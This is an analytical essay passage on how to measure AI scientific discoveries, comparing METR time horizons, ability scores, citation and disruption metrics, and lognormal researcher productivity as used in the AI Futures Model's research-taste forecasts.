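METR's method needs people who have completed the task, and nobody has solved an open problem. An expert can guess how long it would take, as Epoch AI did when it gave three to twelve months for the M23 problem. But METR already relies on guesses for many of its longest tasks, and only about 80% of its guesses are within a factor of four of the true time. METR could check its guesses against measured times because people can do those tasks. If an AI system solves an open problem first, nobody will be able to check the guess, because the time a human would have taken will remain unknown.

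The age of a problem is a poor measure of how much work people have put into it. The unit distance conjecture stood for eighty years, but for most of that time probably few people, if any, were working on it full-time.

Item response theory doesn't need human completion times, but it has trouble with problems that every model fails, because the failures don't show how hard those problems are. Ho and colleagues had a mild form of this difficulty with the newest benchmarks. They think they overestimated how hard these were because few models had scored well on them. Open problems are worse, since a solution becomes public once someone finds it. Later models may succeed by reproducing that solution, so each problem provides about one informative success.

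Neither scale measures scientific significance. A biologist may take years to catalogue the beetles of a forest, while a short argument can settle a famous conjecture. METR also excludes work that people could easily divide, so a thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task. By that rule, a counterexample found by a huge parallel search may be the result of a short task, however much it matters to mathematicians.

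Estimates of latent ability also depend on what the tests contain. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism. Almost all of the benchmarks have answer keys, whereas research also requires judgement about what is worth doing. METR's November update included some tasks that require such judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

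The 50% threshold is also a poor match for discovery, where one success in a hundred attempts may be enough. Suppose a model with a horizon of 27 hours and β equal to 1 is given problems that would each take a person 2,700 hours, or about sixteen months. The formula gives it about a 1% chance of solving each one, so a company that tried 4,000 such problems would expect about forty solutions. This extrapolates the curve far beyond any task METR has timed, but it shows why a forecast of discoveries should include the number of attempts as well as the horizon. Repeating an attempt on the same problem would help less than trying a new one. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

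### Whether the scales predict discoveries

A measure can predict something it doesn't resemble. A barometer measures air pressure, and people use it to forecast rain. Time horizons and ability scores could likewise be useful if discoveries reliably followed increases in them.

Some evidence supports this. Ho and colleagues found that their ability score accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon, although METR's tasks are mostly about software. Their formula for converting scores to horizons can also be roughly tested on later data. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year from GPT-5's score in August 2025, the formula gives a horizon of about 38 hours for November 2026. METR's figure of 27 hours is fairly close, given that the tasks had changed.

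The timing of the first major discoveries also fits. OpenAI announced its unit distance result twelve days after METR warned that the best models were outgrowing its task suite. But almost every measure of AI rose between 2023 and 2026, so nearly any of them would correlate with the number of discoveries. The same objection applies, less strongly, to the 85%.

Other evidence suggests that the scales apply poorly to less tidy work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's index and METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal work. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal horizons about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may come from tasks that are impossible at any length.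 If more than a fifth of short tasks fail for that reason, no task length reaches 80% success. Still, the gap is too large for a forecaster to assume that a benchmark horizon applies to research in general. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and may not extend to other work.

The scales are most likely to predict discoveries in mathematics. The most direct test would give models with different horizons the same open problems and budget, and check whether models with longer horizons solve more of them. The controlled trial on Erdős problems has the right design, but GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of 68 problems, or about two. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%, so a model with twice the true rate could easily have produced the same result.

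## Citations and other impact metrics as anchors

Citations are the usual measure of a result's significance, which time horizons and ability scores do not capture. Researchers who build on a result normally cite the paper that reported it, so the number of citations roughly tracks how much others have used it. Citation counts are public, have no ceiling, and cover more than a century of human papers. A forecaster could therefore say that an AI result ranks in the top 1% of papers in its field by citations, and readers would know what that meant. Researchers have tested these counts for decades and found several ways such a statement can mislead.

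### Raw and normalised citations

The simplest metric is the number of later papers that cite a given paper, but some citations have little to do with the paper's merit. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers also cite papers to provide background, to refute them, or because they know the people who wrote them.

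Raw counts also depend heavily on the field. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compared papers published in 1999. The average mathematics paper had about 6 citations, and the average developmental biology paper had about 39. Papers with 100 citations were roughly fifty times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering.

The standard correction is to divide a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A paper with 30 citations scores 3.0 if that average is 10, and 0.5 if it is 60. By this measure, an aerospace paper with 20 citations (3.5) scores higher than a developmental biology paper with 100 (2.6).

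Radicchi and colleagues found that these scores follow nearly the same lognormal curve in every field they examined. On their fitted curve, the median paper scores 0.52, because a few very high scores pull up the average. A score of 3.0 puts a paper in the top 6%, and the top 1% starts at about 7.4.

They also pooled papers from many fields and checked what share of each field's papers ranked in the top 20%. If the ranking were fair, the share would be about 20% in every field. The standard deviation of the shares across fields was 12.4 percentage points with raw citations and 1.15 points with normalised citations, close to the 1.09 points that chance alone would produce.

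Later work found a less exact match. In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) tested 184 fields and included uncited papers, which Radicchi and colleagues had left out. They set one threshold that 10% of all papers exceeded. Only 7% of crystallography papers exceeded it, compared with 14% in the study of paper and wood materials. In 55 fields the share was below 9% or above 11%, although chance would account for only about 13 such fields. The differences were much larger when they counted citations over three years instead of ten.

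Someone also has to choose which field's average to divide by. The unit distance result answers a question in geometry but also interests number theorists. If two such fields averaged 10 and 60 citations per paper, a paper with 30 citations could score 3.0 using the first average, 0.5 using the second, or 0.86 using the mean of the two.

Normalisation also hides any change that affects a whole field. If AI tools made every paper in a field twice as useful, and every paper then received twice as many citations, the field's average would also double and every score would stay the same. Normalised citations can show how AI-assisted papers compare with other papers from the same year, but not whether the field is producing better work than it did ten years earlier.

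### Citation velocity and late recognition

Most of these studies counted citations over about ten years, but forecasters usually want an answer sooner. Citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations over a fixed early period, is an attempt to provide one. For example, a paper with 60 citations in its first 15 months has a velocity of 4 a month. The measure works for most papers because most attract attention early or not at all.

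The exceptions include some very important papers. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) studied "sleeping beauties", papers that receive few citations for years and then suddenly receive many. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year in between, they measured how far the paper's citations fell below the line and divided that gap by the year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. They then added up the results.

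Suppose two papers start with no citations and peak at 20 in their fifth year. One gains steadily, with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 citations a year, so it never falls below the line and scores 0. The other has none until its fifth year, so it scores 4 + 8 + 12 + 16 = 40. A physics paper from 1951 scored 1,722 because it attracted few citations until 1994.

Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers and found that late recognition came in all degrees, with no gap separating "sleeping beauties" from ordinary papers. Many of the most extreme cases took more than fifty years to be recognized. Mathematics, physics and chemistry produced these cases at higher rates than other fields. This is a problem for a scale of AI discoveries because so many of the results so far are in mathematics.

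Novel work is also slow to gain recognition. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) analysed about a million papers published in 2001. It counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of papers contained any new pair. The most novel 1% of papers in each field had 40% higher odds of being among the 1% most cited after 14 years, which would raise a 1% chance to only about 1.4%.

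In the first three years, however, the most novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited. They became more likely only from the fourth year, and moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. A forecast question that ranked papers by citations after two years would therefore tend to miss the kind of work it was meant to find.

### The disruption index

Citation counts don't distinguish a paper that adds to earlier work from one that replaces it. The disruption index is an attempt to separate the two by looking at what else the citing papers cite. Its formula is

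disruption = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper in question, b is the number that cite both it and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only its references. If these are 60, 20 and 120, the index is 40/200, or 0.20. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means that later researchers used the paper without going back to its sources.

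*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) reports a disruption score of 0.62 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA. Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper, which used established theorems to develop a way of calculating the structure of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers contributed to Nobel prizes, so the index does not measure significance, even when it works as intended.

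In a 2023 Nature study, Park and colleagues applied the index to millions of papers, counting citations over five years. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. The number of highly disruptive papers stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew. Many people took the study as evidence that science was slowing down.

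The decline could also come from errors in the databases. Suppose a database is missing the reference list of the paper in the example above. No later paper then appears to cite its references, so c falls to 0. The 20 papers that cited both now appear to cite only the paper itself, which raises a to 80 and lowers b to 0. The index becomes 80/80, or 1, the highest possible value. Any paper with no recorded references and at least one citation scores 1.

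If such errors become rarer over time, the measured average falls even if science does not change. Suppose the true average is always 0.05. If 20% of reference lists are missing in early years and only 2% in later years, the measured average falls from 0.24 to 0.07.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) argues that errors in the data drove the reported decline in disruptiveness. Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1 in the data behind the study that reported the decline. A bug in plotting software had left these papers out of that study's charts of the scores, but they were still included in its averages. When they were removed, the decline for papers almost disappeared. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that SciSciNet, an open database, listed as having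 no references, and found that 93 did have references.

In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied that the decline remains after the critics' adjustment for missing references. Applying it to their own Web of Science data, they found a fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They also objected to SciSciNet, which has nearly three times as many papers without references as Web of Science. Of the 100 papers the critics sampled, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

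Park and colleagues point out that the critics' own regression also shows a statistically significant decline. But with tens of millions of papers, even a tiny trend would be significant, so the size of the decline matters more. Nature published both sides in August 2026, with the critique now titled *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*. VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works, still says that almost the entire decline disappears, while INSEAD, Park's business school, says it remains large.

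*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that growth in the number of papers published each year also distorts the index. In the example above, if 240 papers instead of 120 cite only the paper's references, the index falls from 0.20 to 0.125, though the paper's own influence has not changed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Alexander Petersen and colleagues allowed for this effect and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

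The index would be a weak anchor even with perfect data. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper cited only three times can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers don't cite its references and no paper outside those three does. That is higher than the average of 0.131 that Park and colleagues report for Nobel-winning papers. Larrègue and Gingras also examined the data behind a 2026 article in Science, which used the index to argue that younger scientists are more disruptive. The countries with the largest shares of papers scoring above zero were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared with 26.9% for China. One explanation they suggest is that researchers in small or poorly funded systems cite local references instead of internationally shared ones.

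### Agreement with expert reviewers

Citations would be easier to trust if they matched the judgement of experts who had read the papers. The largest test of this comes from Britain's Research Excellence Framework, in which panels of academics give each piece of work that universities submit one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour.

Thelwall and colleagues compared provisional scores from the 2021 exercise with normalised citations for 87,739 articles. The correlation was positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Even at 0.5, citations account for only a quarter of the variation in scores. No field had a citation level above which every article earned four stars, so being among the most cited papers does not guarantee that experts will consider a paper excellent.

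Citations agree with reviewers' ratings more closely for groups of papers than for single papers. Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review in the UK*, used data from the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework to compare each university department's share of work rated four-star, the top rating, with its share of papers in the most cited 10%. The correlation was 0.86 in physics and above 0.8 in chemistry, clinical medicine, economics and public health. Replacing the reviewers with citations would have changed a typical physics department's four-star share by about 3 percentage points, compared with an average share of about 30% across all subjects.

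Averaging helps because some papers receive more citations than they deserve and others fewer, and these errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of 100 papers is a tenth of the error for one paper.

In mathematics, however, the correlation across departments was only 0.39. The correlation between the total numbers of four-star and highly cited papers was 0.96, but mostly because large departments have more of both. Traag and Waltman show that two unrelated quality measures can reach a correlation of 0.7 to 0.8 when both are multiplied by department size. A company that releases hundreds of AI-written papers could look impressive on total citations for the same reason.

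The reviewers' scores are also an imperfect standard. Experts disagree with one another, and in 2021, 11 of the 34 panels could consult citation data when their reviewers disagreed. This may have slightly inflated the agreement between scores and citations.

### Why AI-assisted papers attract more citations

Averaging does not remove an error that affects every paper in a group. This is a problem when comparing AI-assisted papers with others, because AI is a popular subject.

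Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, compared scientists who used AI with those who did not across six natural sciences. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, and it identified 310,957 among 41.3 million. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations. Most of the citation advantage comes from publishing more, since dividing one figure by the other gives about 1.6 times as many citations per paper.

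The AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, and measured how widely random batches were spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, apparently because researchers used AI mainly where data were plentiful. Later papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with one another. A scale based on citations alone would show the gain to individual scientists but not the narrower range of topics or the reduced engagement between later papers.

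The citation advantage may partly reflect better research, but it also reflects who adopts AI. Scientists with more money, better data or more ambition may be more likely to use it, and would probably be cited more anyway. The advantage persisted when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers. This makes it less likely that selection explains the whole gap, but the comparison can't rule out differences that emerged later or that publication records don't show.

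The growth of AI research also raises citations to it. Suppose a topic has 100 papers this year and another 100 next year. If each new paper cites ten from the year before, the older papers receive ten citations each on average. If 200 new papers appear instead, the older papers receive twenty each, although they are no better. Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its whole field does not correct for this growth, because the average also includes slower-growing topics.

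Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, and most of the work they studied used older machine-learning methods. Their results show what happens when scientists adopt AI as a tool, but provide little evidence about the significance of theorems that AI systems prove largely by themselves.

### Predicting citations as a test of AI

Some researchers use citations to test how well AI systems judge other people's research. TastyBench is a small benchmark for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It uses citation velocity because this measure needs no expert graders, and because methods that many other researchers can use tend to gain citations quickly.

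The benchmark draws on 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, each with at least 20 citations. It uses the 38 that proposed new algorithms for mathematics, coding or reasoning, and ranks them by average citations per month over the first 15 months. A language model summarises each paper's idea without its results. Other models then compare the summaries in pairs and pick the more promising project, and their choices are converted into a ranking.

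Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly at matching the citation ranking. They did no better when the prompt specified citation velocity as the only goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, but these sections often discuss the results. Even if that figure covers all 38 papers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.72.

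These models are now about a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Testing newer models would not remove the design's other limits. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models never had to tell a useful idea from one that nobody took up. A model could also have excellent taste and still fail to predict which papers would benefit from a famous laboratory's name or good timing, and human researchers might do no better.

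*PreScience* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is a much larger benchmark, with about 100,000 papers from seven areas of AI. One of its four tasks is to predict how many citations a paper will receive in its first year. Models may use papers published up to October 2024 and must make predictions for the following year's papers. Even the best methods made substantial errors, and they did worst on the most highly cited papers, which matter most for forecasting major discoveries.

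Both benchmarks use short periods, so a model that learned to do well on them would be learning what attracts attention early. It might then rank the most novel papers too low, because they are slow to gain citations.

### Gaming and machine-written papers

Citations were easier to interpret when every paper took somebody weeks or months to write. If an AI system can write papers with little effort, it can also produce citations easily. If each of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October release had cited ten of the others, the average paper would have had ten citations on its first day, whereas the average mathematics paper from 1999 had about six after roughly nine years.

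Databases can exclude citations between papers by the same author. This would catch a company that cited itself openly, but not citations between papers that one model had drafted for hundreds of people. The problem can also arise without dishonesty. If many researchers ask similar models for relevant literature, the models may return the same well-known papers, which would then gain citations because they are easy to find.

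A surge in machine-written papers would also distort metrics for work that didn't involve AI. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year, with an average of ten citations each. A paper with 30 citations scores 3.0 relative to that average. Now add 1,000 machine-written papers that nobody cites and that cite nothing in the field. The average falls to five, and the same paper scores 6.0. If the new papers cite earlier work, older papers gain citations, and an older paper's disruption index tends to fall because more papers cite its references.

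Because so many more papers now appear on preprint servers such as arXiv, a citation threshold based on past papers may lose its meaning within a few years. Counting only citations from peer-reviewed papers in established journals would partly address this. It would also make cheating harder, but it would lengthen the delay before citations can be counted and make the measure depend more on the journals' decisions.

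### Questions that citations can settle

Citations are most useful for comparing large groups of papers within one field, several years after publication. For example, one could ask whether more than 15% of the physics papers published in 2026 with a substantial AI contribution will be among that year's 10% most cited physics papers by the end of 2032. If there were 400 such papers and the true share were 10%, the standard error would be 1.5 percentage points, so a result of 15% would be unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 papers, the standard error would be 6.7 points, and chance could easily produce the same result.

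The question should name the database, because Park and Holst's dispute shows how much can depend on that choice. Where possible, it should also compare AI-assisted papers with others on the same topics, to limit the effect of AI's popularity. Even then, a high share would show that other researchers had used the work, which is only part of the evidence that it was significant.

Citations cannot settle whether a single recent result is a breakthrough. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis follows the pattern of other highly novel work, its citations will become informative in about 2030. Mathematicians already know that the theorem matters, because they agreed on its importance long before anyone proved it.

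Comparisons between fields are weak even after many years. Normalisation can show that a theorem and a drug target each rank in the top 1% of their own field, but not that they are equally important. Radicchi and colleagues say of their own measure that a paper with an outstanding score in a very narrow speciality may matter less to science than one with a lower score in a large and competitive field.

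## Placing AI on the distribution of human researchers' productivity

A forecaster can use citations to rate papers, but can also compare an AI system with people, for instance by saying that it produces as much as a scientist in the top 1% of the field. Most readers understand this comparison without explanation, but it means little unless they know how much more the top 1% produce than everyone else.

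### How unequal scientific output is

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the entries under each author's name in part of an index of chemistry papers and in a list of important results from the history of physics. In both sources, the number of authors with n entries was roughly 1/n² of the number with one entry. Out of 1,000 authors, this rule gives about 608 with one paper, 152 with two and six with ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the 6% of authors with at least ten write about 45% of the total.

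In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), the physicist William Shockley found that publication rates at the laboratories he examined were close to lognormal, and he suggested a cause. He argued that to publish a paper, a researcher must find a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write up the work adequately, learn from criticism, decide to submit the paper and persist with the changes a journal requests. Failure at any of these can prevent publication, so Shockley multiplied the eight factors instead of adding them. In his model, a researcher who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

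Multiplying factors leads to a lognormal distribution because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a sum of many independent terms tends to follow a bell curve. The spread of that curve, s, is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output. If each of Shockley's eight factors has a spread of 0.35, one standard deviation raises a factor by 42%, and s is 0.35 × √8, or about 1. A researcher one standard deviation above the median then produces about 2.7 times as much as the median researcher. This assumes the factors are independent, and s is larger if people who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

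Lotka and Shockley counted every paper equally. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, followed the citations that scientists' papers received over whole careers. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any of those in between. They explained this with a simple model,

impact of a paper = Q × p

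where Q is a factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. If a paper draws a p of 10, it gets 30 citations for an author whose Q is 3 and 60 for an author whose Q is 6.

In the model fitted to physicists, the variance of log p was about 0.93 and the variance of log Q was about 0.21, so the stable factor, Q, accounts for only about 18% of the variation between papers. "Luck", p, covers everything that differs between one scientist's papers, including the topic and the co-authors, so some of it may not be random.

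### Converting multiples to percentiles

If output is lognormal and s is the standard deviation of its natural log, a researcher z standard deviations above the median on the log scale produces exp(s × z) times as much as the median researcher. The top 1%'s share of total output also depends on s. The top 1% starts 2.33 standard deviations above the median, and weighting each researcher by output shifts the bell curve of log output to the right by s standard deviations, so the share is the area under a standard bell curve above 2.33 − s.

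| Spread, s | Share produced by the top 1% | Multiple of the median at the 99th percentile | Multiple at 3 standard deviations | Multiple at 9 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 3% | 2.8 | 3.7 | about 50 |
| 1.0 | 9% | 10 | 20 | about 8,100 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 33 | 90 | about 730,000 |

To place an AI system on the distribution, one expresses its output as a multiple of the median researcher's and divides the natural logarithm of that multiple by s. Suppose a system produces four times as much as the median researcher. The same system would be in the top 0.1% if s is 0.44, the top 8% if s is 1, and the top 18% if s is 1.5.

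The phrase "an average researcher" is ambiguous because it can refer to the mean or the median. If productivity is lognormal, the mean is exp(s²/2) times the median, where s is the standard deviation of log productivity. A researcher with mean output is at the 69th percentile when s = 1 and at the 77th when s = 1.5.

### Past output and predictable output

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd distinguish between ex post performance, which is what people achieved, and ex ante performance, which is what an observer could have predicted beforehand. The distinction affects which spread to use, because ex post performance includes luck that nobody could have foreseen and is therefore always more unequal.

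The physicists' figures show how large the gap can be. The combined spread of Q and luck is about 1.07, so the top 1% of papers receive about 10% of all citations. The spread of Q alone is about 0.46, so if every physicist wrote the same number of papers, the 1% with the highest Q could be expected to receive only about 3% of the citations. Allowing for differences in the number of papers, which Sinatra and colleagues also estimated, raises the spread to about 0.85 and the share to 7%. But the number of papers a physicist writes is only fully known once their career is over.

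One of several objections in the comments on the post was that "heavy-tailed" is a poor label for a lognormal distribution, because a lognormal with a small spread is almost indistinguishable from a bell curve. Daniel and Todd had cited a meta-analysis of simpler jobs, such as cook and mail carrier, in which the top 1% accounted for 3% to 3.7% of the total. A lognormal with a spread of 0.44 gives about the same share. The share produced by the top 1% is therefore more informative than whether the distribution is heavy-tailed.

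Another objection was that small advantages bring large rewards in some markets. Among bestselling authors, the top 1% stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author, but that doesn't make them 25 times as talented. The commenter thought citations worked similarly, since people tend to cite one paper on a subject even if the next best is nearly as good. Daniel and Todd agreed that outcomes can be more unequal than talent.

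Commenters also doubted that anyone could pick the best performers in advance. One piece of evidence that this is possible came from a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Of the inventions it rated highest, 55% succeeded commercially, compared with none of those it rated lowest. However, success was a yes-or-no measure, so the result doesn't show whether the programme could identify the few inventions that would earn the most.

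Luck adds an error of about 0.43 to an estimate of a physicist's log Q based on five papers, nearly as much as the true spread between physicists. With 100 papers the error would fall to about 0.1, but few people write that many. AI systems are easier to measure precisely, because an evaluator can run the same model on hundreds of new problems. A company's announced successes don't allow the same precision, because the number of attempts behind them is usually unknown.

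### The AI Futures Model's scale of research taste

The AI Futures Model relies on a conversion of this kind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built the model to predict when AI will automate the research that improves AI. One of the model's main quantities is research taste, which determines how much a company learns from each experiment it runs.

The model assigns a taste of 1 to the median human researcher and 3.7 to a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, roughly three standard deviations higher. It places AI systems on the same bell curve, where they gain a fixed number of human standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for software improvements). An exponential function converts standard deviations into taste. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, and the company's overall taste is the mean of those who remain.

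A factor of 3.7 over three standard deviations implies s = ln(3.7)/3, or 0.44. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.55, so an AI system nine standard deviations above the median would have 3.7³, or about 50, times the median taste. If s were 1, it would have about 8,100 times the median. The original figure of 3.7 is a judgement. With s at 0.44, researchers differ in taste about as much as cooks differ in output.

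The choice affects the model's most dramatic prediction. In the model, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to taste but falls as efficiency rises, by an exponent β that represents how much harder new ideas become to find. If physical compute is fixed and each doubling of efficiency brings m doublings of taste, the growth rate is proportional to

efficiency^(m − β)

When m is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the last even if only taste improves, a scenario called a taste-only singularity. Suppose AI gains half a standard deviation per doubling and β is 0.5. At s = 0.44, m is 0.32, so progress slows, while at s = 1, m is 0.72, so progress accelerates until it approaches physical limits.

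A larger spread can also push a forecast date later if the forecast starts from a measured growth rate in taste itself. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models design machine-learning experiments and found that this efficiency had doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. At that rate, going from the median researcher to one three standard deviations above takes about six months if the gap is a factor of 3.7, and thirteen months if it is a factor of 20. A forecaster who changes s therefore has to know whether the evidence on AI progress was measured in standard deviations or in multiples.

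One reader of the model said they had no idea whether a person nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. One author replied that the model limits taste, so it grows more slowly than the exponential at high levels, and that the exponential is mainly an approximation for the human range. The author also cited a survey of 12 people, but warned to take it "with a huge grain of salt". If every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, the gain per standard deviation should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. In the survey, the median ratio between the two gains was 1.01 if the answers referred to a population of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if they referred to a population of 100.

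The survey's 12 answers give limited support for the shape of the curve among humans. A ratio near 1 fits a spread of 0.44 and a spread of 1 equally well, so it isn't evidence of how steep the curve is. The survey also doesn't test the use of the mean to combine researchers. The same reader suspected that the very best researchers contribute more than their number and taste imply, because they set a laboratory's direction. The author accepted that another way of combining researchers might be better, but said the team had not had time to add one.

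The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed these figures only a little. Eli Lifland raised his factor for top researchers from 3.7 to 4 after seeing early results from TasteVal, Daniel Kokotajlo kept his at 4, and Brendan Halstead used 4.35. If the top researcher is again taken as three standard deviations above the median, these factors imply spreads of 0.46 to 0.49, and taste 64 to 82 times the median at nine standard deviations. The spreads are close to the 0.46 for physicists' Q, but this is weak support for them, since Q measures citations per paper and taste measures progress per experiment.

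How fast AI taste improves seems to matter more at present. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in large-scale AI research as on their small tasks.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the model's forecasts had been too conservative. They inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given this less than a 4% chance. They then kept only the simulations that matched the new figure. In the median case, AI's research taste equalled that of a median researcher in September 2026, and AI matched the best human researcher by February 2027. A simpler extrapolation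 of research taste put the second milestone in July or September 2027.

The September placement is inferred from one company's speed of progress, and TasteVal gives a higher placement. The best model it tested, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts to reach their scores, and the comparison on each task was with the best of at least two experts. With s = 0.44, a factor of 2.3 puts the model 1.9 standard deviations above those experts. One likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal covers only designing experiments and interpreting results on tasks with clear scores, whereas taste in the AI Futures Model also includes setting research directions.

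The factor of 2.3 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At s = 0.44, that corresponds to 0.3 to 3.4 standard deviations above the experts, so the model's rank is very uncertain even with a direct comparison.

### Whether output measures ability

A researcher's percentile for output is also their percentile for ability only if researchers have similar resources and receive credit for their own work. Depending on how joint papers are credited, researchers who did equal work can appear equally productive or extremely unequal. Lotka credited every joint paper to its senior author. Suppose five chemists contribute equally to four papers, and the same chemist is senior author on all of them. Under Lotka's rule, that chemist has four papers and the others have none. If each author gets full credit, all five have four papers, and if they split the credit, each has 0.8.

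Resources have a similar effect. A scientist with a large laboratory and secure funding will usually publish more than an equally able scientist without them, and success makes it easier to get more funding and good collaborators. Some of these advantages also raise Q. If readers cite a well-known physicist's papers partly because of the name, the physicist's Q rises even if the papers are no better.

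Resources are hard to ignore when measuring an AI's productivity, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. The 722 papers in OpenAI's October release are about 360 times the annual output of a mathematician who writes two papers a year. If the natural log of researchers' output has a standard deviation of 1, that is 5.9 standard deviations above such a mathematician, which about one person in 500 million would reach. OpenAI could have raised this figure without improving the model by running it on twice as many problems of the same difficulty.

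Fixing the budget helps, but the comparison can depend on which resource is fixed. TasteVal gave humans and models the same amount of computing for their experiments. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including salary. For the cost of one expert run, a company could run the model about 32 times and keep the best result, which would probably put the model further ahead. Those extra runs would not be possible if the limit were the number of graphics processors, as it may be in some laboratories.

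The result depends on the measure of output as much as on the budget. TasteVal's doubling time of 3.0 months is based on how much computing a model needs to reach a given score. Jaffe and Sherburn found a doubling time of 14.6 months when they ignored computing and compared only final scores. Over a year, the first rate multiplies output by 16 and the second by 1.8. With s = 0.44, the same models would be gaining 6.3 human standard deviations a year by the first measure and 1.3 by the second. The spread among humans probably also differs between the two measures, so each needs its own s, and an estimate from citations or paper counts can't be applied directly to the efficiency of experiments.

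The population of human researchers also changes. Ekerdt's *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* uses American data from 1960 to 2021 to estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 37% to 53% as the sector grew and drew in people with less aptitude for research. If everyone in the distribution had moved down by that proportion, a researcher at the old median would now be at about the 85th to 96th percentile with s = 0.44. An AI system could therefore rise in the ranking without improving. Comparing it with a fixed group, such as people who held research posts in 2025, would avoid this.

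### Beyond the human range

Human data can't show what nine standard deviations above the median means, because no human is that far above it. On a bell curve, the best of ten million researchers would be about 5.2 standard deviations above the median, and someone nine standard deviations above it would occur about once in nine quintillion people.

Two curves that nearly agree within the human range can diverge widely beyond it. Suppose each standard deviation adds 0.9 to taste instead of multiplying it by 1.55. Both rules give 1 at the median and 3.7 at three standard deviations above it. At two, the additive rule gives 2.8 and the multiplicative rule 2.4, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. At nine, they give about 9 and about 50.

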